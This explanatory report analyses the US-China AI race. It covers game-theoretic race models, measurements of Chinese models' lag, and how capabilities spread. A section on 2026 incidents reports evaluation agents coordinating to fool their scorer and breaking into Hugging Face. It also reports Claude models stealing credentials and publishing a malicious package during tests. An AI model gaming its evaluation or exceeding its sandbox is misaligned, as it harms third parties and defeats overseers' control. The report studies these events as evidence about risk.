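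Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that Amodei used his September essay to ask Washington to withhold chips and crack down on smuggling and remote access. Amodei also said that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry called the essay fearmongering, and Trump said that calls for a slowdown were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Anthropic expects talks with China to go best when the American advantage is large. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks that China will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual one. Both could be right if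 a long American lead persuades China to negotiate, but China will only sign a deal that ends that lead.

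## The view that the leader and the race are the greater danger

A new capability can be dangerous even while only the leader has it, though both of the previous views treat it as safe during that period. The leader can lose control of its own model on the first day. The time other developers need to catch up then gives no protection, and people are exposed until a defence is built.

Some people think the greater danger comes from the American companies in the lead and from the race itself, rather than from China. The most capable systems are American, and so were the agents in the most serious known incidents of 2026. A close rival also gives American companies a reason to hurry, which can make their systems more dangerous even if the rival never builds anything dangerous.

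### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and bring back a hidden answer, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards in its public products to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

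Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated what happened next. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside a shared store of software packages. The agents soon worked out the flags by a shortcut, but they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had done it and wanted to learn how to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, mainly to look for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

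Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and announced it on 21 July. It had missed earlier signs, including an agent's use of a message board, which one of its teams saw in late May. After an alarm on 27 June, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning.

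The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor had left the connection open.

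Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it realised the target was real. Anthropic considers these incidents closer to a failure of its test set-up than a failure of the models. The company is encouraged that the newest model behaved best, but admits that three cases are weak evidence.

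These incidents are good evidence that a leader's models can do harm before release, when the public has had no time to prepare. They are poor evidence about the race, because neither company blames competition, with China or anyone else, in its account. OpenAI points to faults in the models' training and to monitoring that it had not applied to these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

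The comparison with China is also weaker than it looks, because the public knows about most of these incidents only through the companies' own disclosures. Anthropic looked for incidents only after OpenAI's announcement, and the two organisations it had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. A developer that never looked, or that looked and kept quiet, would appear to have had no incidents. Chinese laboratories publish little about safety, so the lack of a comparable known Chinese case is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen there. Hugging Face did disclose its break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so a large incident may become public even if the developer stays silent, though the developer might not be identified.

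American openness may not last either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

### Racing to the precipice

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model from Joe Carlsmith to explain why a race makes developers more likely to build AI that is more capable than they can handle. The *capability frontier* is the level of ability that a developer has reached, and the *safety range* is the highest level that it can develop or use safely. If the frontier is about to exceed the safety range, the developer has to hold back, which is hard with a rival close behind. Racing also shortens the time spent at each level, so the AI systems at that level contribute less to safety research before stronger ones replace them.

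*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

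Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, the follower can win by choosing a level just below 0.6, because that makes up for the 0.3 it lacks in capability. Winning is then worth almost 0.6 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. So the follower cuts its precautions, and the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead.

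This goes on until the leader is down to 0.6. To win now, the follower would have to go below 0.3, which would make winning worth slightly less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the follower gains nothing by going lower. The leader wins, with a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

In general, if Δ is the gap in capability between the top two teams, the leader's safety level is

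*s* = Δ / *e*,

up to a maximum of 1. If enmity rises to 1 and the gap stays at 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the gap also shrinks to 0.1, it is 90 per cent. At full enmity the leader can spend its lead on safety but can't spend any more than that.

The follower builds nothing in any of these cases. It loses every time, and all the danger comes from the precautions that the leader gave up to stay ahead of it. (The percentages are illustrations. Nobody knows how to turn a lag of six months into a value of Δ.)

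### More teams and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens on average when capabilities are random. They draw each team's capability from a range between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. For µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
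| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. If everyone's capability is public, the runner-up tends to be closer to the leader in a larger field. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

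Knowledge of rivals' strength is dangerous in this model for a similar reason. Without it, a strong team assumes it is probably ahead and takes care. If the team knows a rival is just behind, it cuts corners however strong it is. Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk; with two teams and full knowledge, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 42 to 23 per cent.

The model treats teams, not countries, as the competitors, which weakens the case for blaming the race on China. If the two best developers are both American, competition between them may set the pace, and the leader would then take the same shortcuts even if every Chinese developer shut down.

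China could still matter if the enmity is greater. Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese rival is 0.4 behind with an enmity of 1. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5 against the American rival but only 0.4 against the Chinese one, so the Chinese rival hurries the leader more despite being four times as far behind. Armstrong and colleagues use a single level of enmity for everyone, but their reasoning also applies when the levels differ.

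### Luck

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds it to the model. The paper calls a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely, and its formula represents decisiveness with a parameter *m*. A state that is 0.1 ahead in performance wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if *m* is 6 and 99 per cent if *m* is 50. Decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners on safety does more to raise a state's chance of winning.

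Luck also changes the finding about knowledge. States that see they are close together drop their precautions, as before, but states that see they are far apart compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger only in highly decisive races. Other races are safer when states know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own. Published estimates of China's lag may therefore calm or alarm American developers, depending on how decisive people think the AI race is.

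The United States led the missile race of the 1950s but hurried because it thought it was behind. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Americans built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961, when they learned of their mistake, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 they had more than 1,000. American AI developers could hurry for the same reason if Chinese developers or American politicians exaggerate China's capabilities.

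### Laggards who gamble

A follower can also act recklessly itself. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study two states that repeatedly choose whether to use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state can use the strongest version it can build or a weaker, safer one. Either state can cause a disaster that harms both.

A laggard with little chance of winning tends to wait, and so does one that is only moderately hostile. The dangerous laggard is hostile and has a decent chance of winning if it acts at once with technology it doesn't fully understand. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who cuts across the grass because he is too far back to win fairly but not far enough back to give up. The laggard's gamble may push the leader to take more risk too, since the leader can prevent a disaster by winning first. If the laggard catches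 up, it can reach the same performance more safely, and the danger to everyone falls.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little experimental support for this view. Participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. But people playing a game in an experiment have much less to lose than a government or a company.

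The two models have different implications for the American lead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a wider gap between rivals who can see each other's progress makes the leader safer, which supports the case for tighter chip controls. In the later model, the effect of a wider gap depends on how far behind the follower ends up. Pushing Chinese developers from six months behind to 14 might persuade them to give up, or it might lead a patient rival to take more risks. This result also assumes that a state can win from behind if its technology works. In both models, reducing enmity between the rivals never raises the risk.

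Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can backfire. In one of their examples, where enmity between the two states is low, both use the strongest version they have whenever its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, neither uses the technology while one of them is behind. Cutting the chance from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore lead both states to use it, making a disaster more likely overall. This matters for proposals to share safety techniques with China. The effect is weaker between bitter rivals, who may already be using their riskiest technology.

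### Whether there is a prize

All these models assume that finishing first is worth a lot. Armstrong and colleagues explicitly limit theirs to races in which the winner gains a large advantage. If a follower can match any AI system within six months, the winner may get only six months of extra sales and some prestige. Few people would risk a catastrophe for that, so the pressure to cut corners on safety would be much weaker than in the models.

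But belief in a prize is enough to start a race. Albert Einstein wrote after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recall. They also cite Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces the case against AI safety rules to a similar belief, that racing ahead without them makes a country more secure. If American officials and executives believe this, American companies will be under pressure to race whether or not it is true.

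OpenAI's response to the break-in suggests that the pressure has limits. It paused one kind of training for the models it meant to release, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It said the work had caused significant delays. A company that expected to lose everything by arriving a few weeks late would be unlikely to do this, though it took a serious incident to prompt these steps.

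### Slowing down together

The most practical objection is that a slower leader may only pass the danger to the follower. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have abilities comparable to those of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had stopped for good in June, another developer's agents might have done something similar later, perhaps under worse monitoring. A leader that slows down alone also uses up its lead. In the first race model, with full enmity, the chance of disaster in the final stretch rises from 70 to 90 per cent when the leader's gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1. This would matter less if Chinese developers also slowed down because they had nothing to copy.

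Amodei tried to answer this in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) summarises the purpose of his proposed slowdown as giving safety research and institutions time to catch up. He proposed that laboratories let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

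*Cooperating against Catastrophe* explores when such a plan could hold. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily in the background, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of it. If the danger is low enough and a further condition on how the firms value the future is met, two firms that start level with safety research will race for ever. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or pacing can last, because each firm does best to race if the other races and can do best to hold back if the other does. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but both firms could still race.

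Each firm's expectations about the other therefore matter a great deal. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a related finding by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Evaluators inside each laboratory could help, but American companies could be confident that China was pacing itself only if evaluators worked in Chinese laboratories too. Beijing, which dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering, had little reason to let them in while he was also asking Washington to withhold chips.

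Beijing's reaction to chip controls could increase the danger, even if that reaction is unfair. In the first race model, a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 give the leader a safety level of 0.4 and a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If chip controls widened the gap to 0.3 but the quarrel over them raised enmity to 1, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.3 and the chance of disaster would rise to 70 per cent, even though the United States would have a longer lead.

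## How far behind Chinese models are

Whether the lag is four months or nine matters under all three views. Published figures for 2026 range from about two months to nine, but both ends are weakly supported, because the two-month figure is based on DeepSeek's own test scores and the nine-month figure is a forecast. Independent measurements mostly fall between four and eight months.

### From test scores to months

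Testers match a Chinese model with an earlier American one and count the months between their releases, as AISI did with GLM-5.2. Deciding what counts as a match is difficult because models have different strengths. In tests by CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 97 per cent to 92 on a set of competition mathematics problems, but lost by 44 per cent to 60 at rewriting programs in another programming language. Testers have to combine results like these into a single level of ability before they can count the months.

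Averaging the percentages works badly, because the same difference in ability produces a wide gap in scores on some tests and almost none on others. CAISI instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that works out from one set of exam results both how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the models are the students. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

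*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))),

so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. For its trend over time, CAISI fitted these abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. It gave equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI then rescales the scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves a task three times out of four has odds of 3. A lead of *d* points multiplies the odds by 10^(*d*/400), which is about 3.2 for 200 points. If the stronger of two models solves a task half the time, its odds are 1. A model 200 points weaker has odds of 1/3.2, or about 0.32, so it solves the task about 24 per cent of the time (0.32/1.32).

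CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, Opus 4.6 999, and GPT-5.5, then the best American model in the comparison, 1,260. At those scores, V4 Pro would solve only about 7 per cent of the tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

The same 200 points can also nearly disappear if the test is easy:

| Chance that the stronger model solves the task | Chance for a model 200 points weaker |
|---|---|
| 99% | 97% |
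| 90% | 74% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 10% | 3% |

A newspaper that compared the two models on tasks of the first kind could truthfully report a gap of 2 per cent.

### What the government testers found

CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. It found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old at the time. CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it could not pick ones on which V4 Pro did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a well-known science test, so it is unlikely to have set the model up wrongly.

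Two months later GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model's overall ability with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability with that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Counting back from GLM-5.2's release on 16 June gives lags of about six months overall and a little over four in cyber. Z.ai itself had placed the model's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would make the lag two months at most, and Axios reported that it could match Opus 4.8 as an agent. In CAISI's tests it came well short of that. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

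| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
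| Building attacks on a browser component (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Chinese models now score almost as well as the leading models on exam questions, but they are further behind on tasks where a model has to write code, run it, and correct itself over many steps. In ExploitBench, for example, a model gets a flawed version of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can.

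The gap was also uneven in November 2025, when CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 93 per cent on one mathematics test, compared with 92 for GPT-5, but only 40 per cent on CyBench, the set of security puzzles, compared with GPT-5's 74. Any overall estimate of the lag therefore averages fields where Chinese models have practically caught up and fields where they haven't. The fields where they are still behind include several that matter for safety.

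AISI tested only cyber ability, but in more depth. Its 70 short tasks range from 18 that a technically minded beginner could do to eight that need more than ten years' experience. AISI gave each model five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, so its average did not come from the easy tasks alone. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older. These matches held when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and let the models work for much longer.

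The 32-step attack on a simulated company network was harder for both models. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even at release. AISI can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for that step or because it loses track of a long plan. A better harness might fix the planning problem but probably not the lack of skill, so the gap of nearly seven months measured on this range could shrink without anyone training a new model.

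AISI's finding that the lag has narrowed since 2025 is less well supported than its measurements of the two models, because the 2025 figures come from internal tests and the newer ones are based on two models released within two months of each other.

### Counting day by day

Another measure of the lag comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many published test results into one score for each model. For every day since 2023, Epoch AI calculated how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model available that day. This lag averaged seven months through the end of 2025 and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

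A newer count by Epoch AI, covering January to late May 2026, compares open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons largely coincide because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The average lag was four months, or six under a stricter rule. The looser rule treats an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores, so noisier data tends to produce a shorter lag. The stricter rule requires the open model's estimated score to be higher. Under that rule, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it came out in April 2026, because Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed its score of 151.6 on 18 November 2025.

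The same data can also give a third estimate of about seven months. The open models were 8 points behind on average, and according to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. Estimates of four, six and seven months are all defensible for the same five months of releases.

A lag averaged over every day also differs from one measured only on release days. Moonshot's major releases usually come six months apart, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose Moonshot is the only follower, and each of its new models matches an American one that is four months old. The lag is four months on release day, then grows by a day each day until it reaches ten months just before the next release. The average is seven months.

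In the worst case, defenders have four months between the American model gaining an ability and the new Moonshot model only just matching it. If the new model narrowly misses the ability, they have until the next release, up to ten months after the American model. Nobody knows in advance which abilities the new model will have, so a cautious defender would plan for four months. Several Chinese developers release models at different times, so the waits are shorter than in this example.

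### Where things stood in December 2026

In Epoch's most recent estimate, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on a cyber-only version of the index. The closed frontier had reached the same score six to seven months earlier. The estimate doesn't cover other fields, although Tom's Hardware presents it as a gap in "intelligence". The gap is also longer than the four months that AISI measured for GLM-5.2 on short tasks, but that alone doesn't prove that it has grown, because the two organisations use different tests and count in different ways.

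December estimates of the overall lag are similar. ChinaTalk gives six or seven months, based mainly on Epoch's work, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half.

Press reports differ on how far Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, trails the leading models in scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on a range of tests. Tom's Hardware reports 47 points for Kimi and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, the leading American model. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports a gap of only 11 or 12 points from the top closed models. The two reports may have compared different models or used different editions of the ranking.

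Either figure is much larger than the three points that separated the best open model from the best closed one at the start of September. Some of the change comes from Artificial Analysis altering its set of tests, since Chinese models do worse on some of the new ones, such as a test of how often a model makes things up. Tom's Hardware also describes a real jump in ability among the American companies. So the gap on this ranking has probably widened, but nobody can convert it into months without scoring the older American models on the same set of tests.

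The nine-month figure also comes from Tom's Hardware, which doesn't name a source for it. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated the lag at three to six months in September, and the forecast is that it would grow to about nine if American measures against distillation slow Chinese developers further. There is some evidence of a slowdown. Reuters reported in The Business Times in late November that Z.ai had missed its planned date for GLM-5.5 and might not release it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected that losing all access to computing power abroad would stretch its six-month interval to a year or more and delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027.

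Longer intervals would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as good as before. In the illustration above, if Moonshot released once a year, it would start four months behind, reach 16 months just before its next release, and average ten. But other followers are still releasing models. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in the same week as the report of its delays and claimed that the model's new design lets it match models about three or four times its size. MiniMax launched M4 soon afterwards. So a nine-month lag is a plausible guess for 2027, but it doesn't describe December 2026.

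China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, but China may take longer to match Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and in December 80,000 Hours still expected China to have a model as good "within months". If that is right, China will need more than eight months to match it. The lag would be longer for Mythos because it was a large jump in ability.

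### Why the figures disagree

Models can score higher on public tests because developers trained them on similar problems or because the answers leaked into the training data. Both are less likely with private tests. Two of CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro used unpublished problems, and the model did poorly on both, scoring 46 per cent to Opus 4.6's 63 on abstract puzzles and 44 to 60 on rewriting programs. Epoch AI also says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and that its own estimate may therefore understate the gap.

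Secrecy does not fully explain the gap, because Chinese models also trail badly on CAISI's hacking puzzles and ExploitBench, which are both public. Some of the gap seems to come from the kind of work involved, since practice on exam questions will not teach a model to build an attack.

Z.ai has a particular reason to care about public tests, because its scores on rankings such as that of Artificial Analysis have a very direct effect on its share price, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to the usual tests and somewhat weakened its more general ability by doing so, though he offers this as an impression. Even on the 35 tests it chose to publish, Moonshot did not claim to have passed the best American model. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol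 on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

The smallest estimates of the gap compare test scores rather than months. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the best Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind, the lowest figure on record. The number comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put the gap at about 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to Inc. Russia. On LiveBench, one of the rankings cited, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 in September and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models there were Chinese. Models can be 3 per cent behind in scores and still several months behind, because good models get similar scores on tests that most of them can nearly complete.

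The measured lag also depends on how well testers bring out a model's ability. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used Z.ai's instructions for formatting answers, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without them. If a few lines of text can make that much difference, an attacker who spends weeks adjusting an open-weight model may get more out of it than the testers did, which would make the lag shorter for that attacker than the published figure.

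Counting the models that American companies keep to themselves would make the lag longer. Epoch dates each model from its public release and leaves out models without enough published results. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, and its author adds two months to the lag as a personal estimate. That would put the gap between the most advanced systems in the two countries' laboratories at eight or nine months.

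Finally, the figures apply only to users who can run the model. Mozilla's September report on open-source AI, as described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, compares models that run in well-equipped data centres. The best open model that fitted on a single server scored 10 points lower than the top one on the Artificial Analysis ranking, and the best that fitted on a single processor scored 23 points lower. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends at least 64 AI processors to run it. A government can manage this easily, but a small criminal group would have to rent the hardware, use a hosting company that might notice what the group was doing, or settle for a weaker model that lags further behind.

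### What a steady lag can hide

A lag in months measures time, and the difference in ability it stands for depends on how fast the leader is moving. METR measures ability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If that length doubles every *T* months, a leader who is *L* months ahead can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*).

With a six-month lag, the American model can manage tasks about 1.8 times as long as the Chinese model can if task length doubles every seven months, and about 2.8 times as long if it doubles every four. When the American model can manage ten-hour tasks, the Chinese one manages five and a half hours in the first case and three and a half in the second. If the doubling time shortened from seven months to four, the Chinese model would fall much further behind in capability even though the lag was still six months.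 The capability gap matters most in direct contests, such as when attackers and defenders search the same software for flaws.

GLM-5.2 shows the same effect in cyber. It was a little over four months behind there, compared with six months overall, but its ExploitBench score was barely more than a third of Mythos Preview's because the American frontier had jumped in the intervening months. In its report on later government tests of Kimi K3, The Decoder describes CAISI's cyber trends since early 2025 as rising for both countries, with the Chinese models consistently behind.

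Mozilla's analysis of METR's data, by contrast, suggests that the gap is narrowing. It puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones and estimates that the length of tasks they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Few people seem to expect that, especially after the delays at Z.ai and Moonshot, and small errors in either rate would change the date substantially. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

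## How capabilities pass from leader to follower

A lag of six or seven months is surprisingly short given that, by 80,000 Hours' estimate, America has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Chinese developers make up some of the difference with skill, and a capability is also easier to reproduce once another company has it. Training gets cheaper every year, anyone who can open an account can query the leader's model, and American chips are available to rent. A spy could also steal the finished model.

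A dangerous capability usually has to pass through two stages before it reaches criminals. First a follower's model acquires it, which takes months. Then the follower publishes the weights, which can take days, as it did with Kimi K3.

### Falling costs

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why an ability would spread even if nobody copied anything. Better hardware buys more computing operations for each dollar, and better algorithms get more performance out of each operation. If a developer invests *i* dollars in training, the performance of its model is

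*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *f*ₕ turns dollars into operations and *f*ₐ turns operations into performance. Both improve with time. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, so more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given sum also buys a better model each year, which they call the performance effect. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

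For language models, a widely cited estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. The plausible range runs from five months to 14, and the data stop in 2023. Pilz and colleagues add that AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years. Together, the central estimates divide the cost by four each year (2^(12/8) × 2^(12/24) = 4). This is what happens to the cost of a model that takes $100 million to train today:

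| Years from now | Algorithms halve the need every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $39 million | $25 million | $13 million |
| 2 | $15 million | $6 million | $1.8 million |
| 3 | $6 million | $1.6 million | $240,000 |

A large criminal organisation could pay any of the sums in the bottom row, but it would also need engineers who can train such a model, and they are scarce.

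The leader benefits from the same savings. By the time a smaller developer can afford to match a frontier model, the leader has usually increased its own spending and built a better one. The access effect can therefore spread a dangerous ability widely while the leader stays ahead. The exception is an ability with a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement has had little value since. If a dangerous ability has a similar ceiling, followers eventually catch up, and defenders can no longer count on having the stronger model.

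Secrecy slows the spread of capabilities from leader to follower. OpenAI described GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues expect unpublished improvements to spread through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change companies, which takes longer than learning from a published paper.

Falling computing requirements alone can't explain how close China is to the frontier. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power, and no prospect of more, would have to wait for better algorithms to halve the requirement four times. That would take 32 months on the central estimate, with a range of 20 to 56. Chinese developers catch up much faster because their stock of chips is growing and they get help.

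### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends a strong model (the teacher) many questions, stores the answers, and trains its own model (the student) to reproduce them. Each round of training adjusts the student's weights to make the next word of the teacher's answer slightly more probable. The most valuable answers include the teacher's reasoning, because the student can't learn how the teacher reached a result from the result alone.

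Distillation is an ordinary practice. American companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI used distillation for its open model Olmo 3. The think tank CNAS, where Remler works, calls distillation adversarial when developers subject to a foreign adversary get around a provider's controls to do it on a large scale (CNAS 2026). Distillers can save a lot because they skip much of the work of finding out what to teach a model. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024.

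OpenAI said in early 2025 that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that Chinese companies had moved beyond collecting its models' reasoning. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, the letter describes pipelines that combine AI-generated training data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences between answers. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

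Later counts were larger. In June Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. By September Anthropic had larger counts for several developers, which it published in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The last column of the table below divides each count by the length of its period.

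| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
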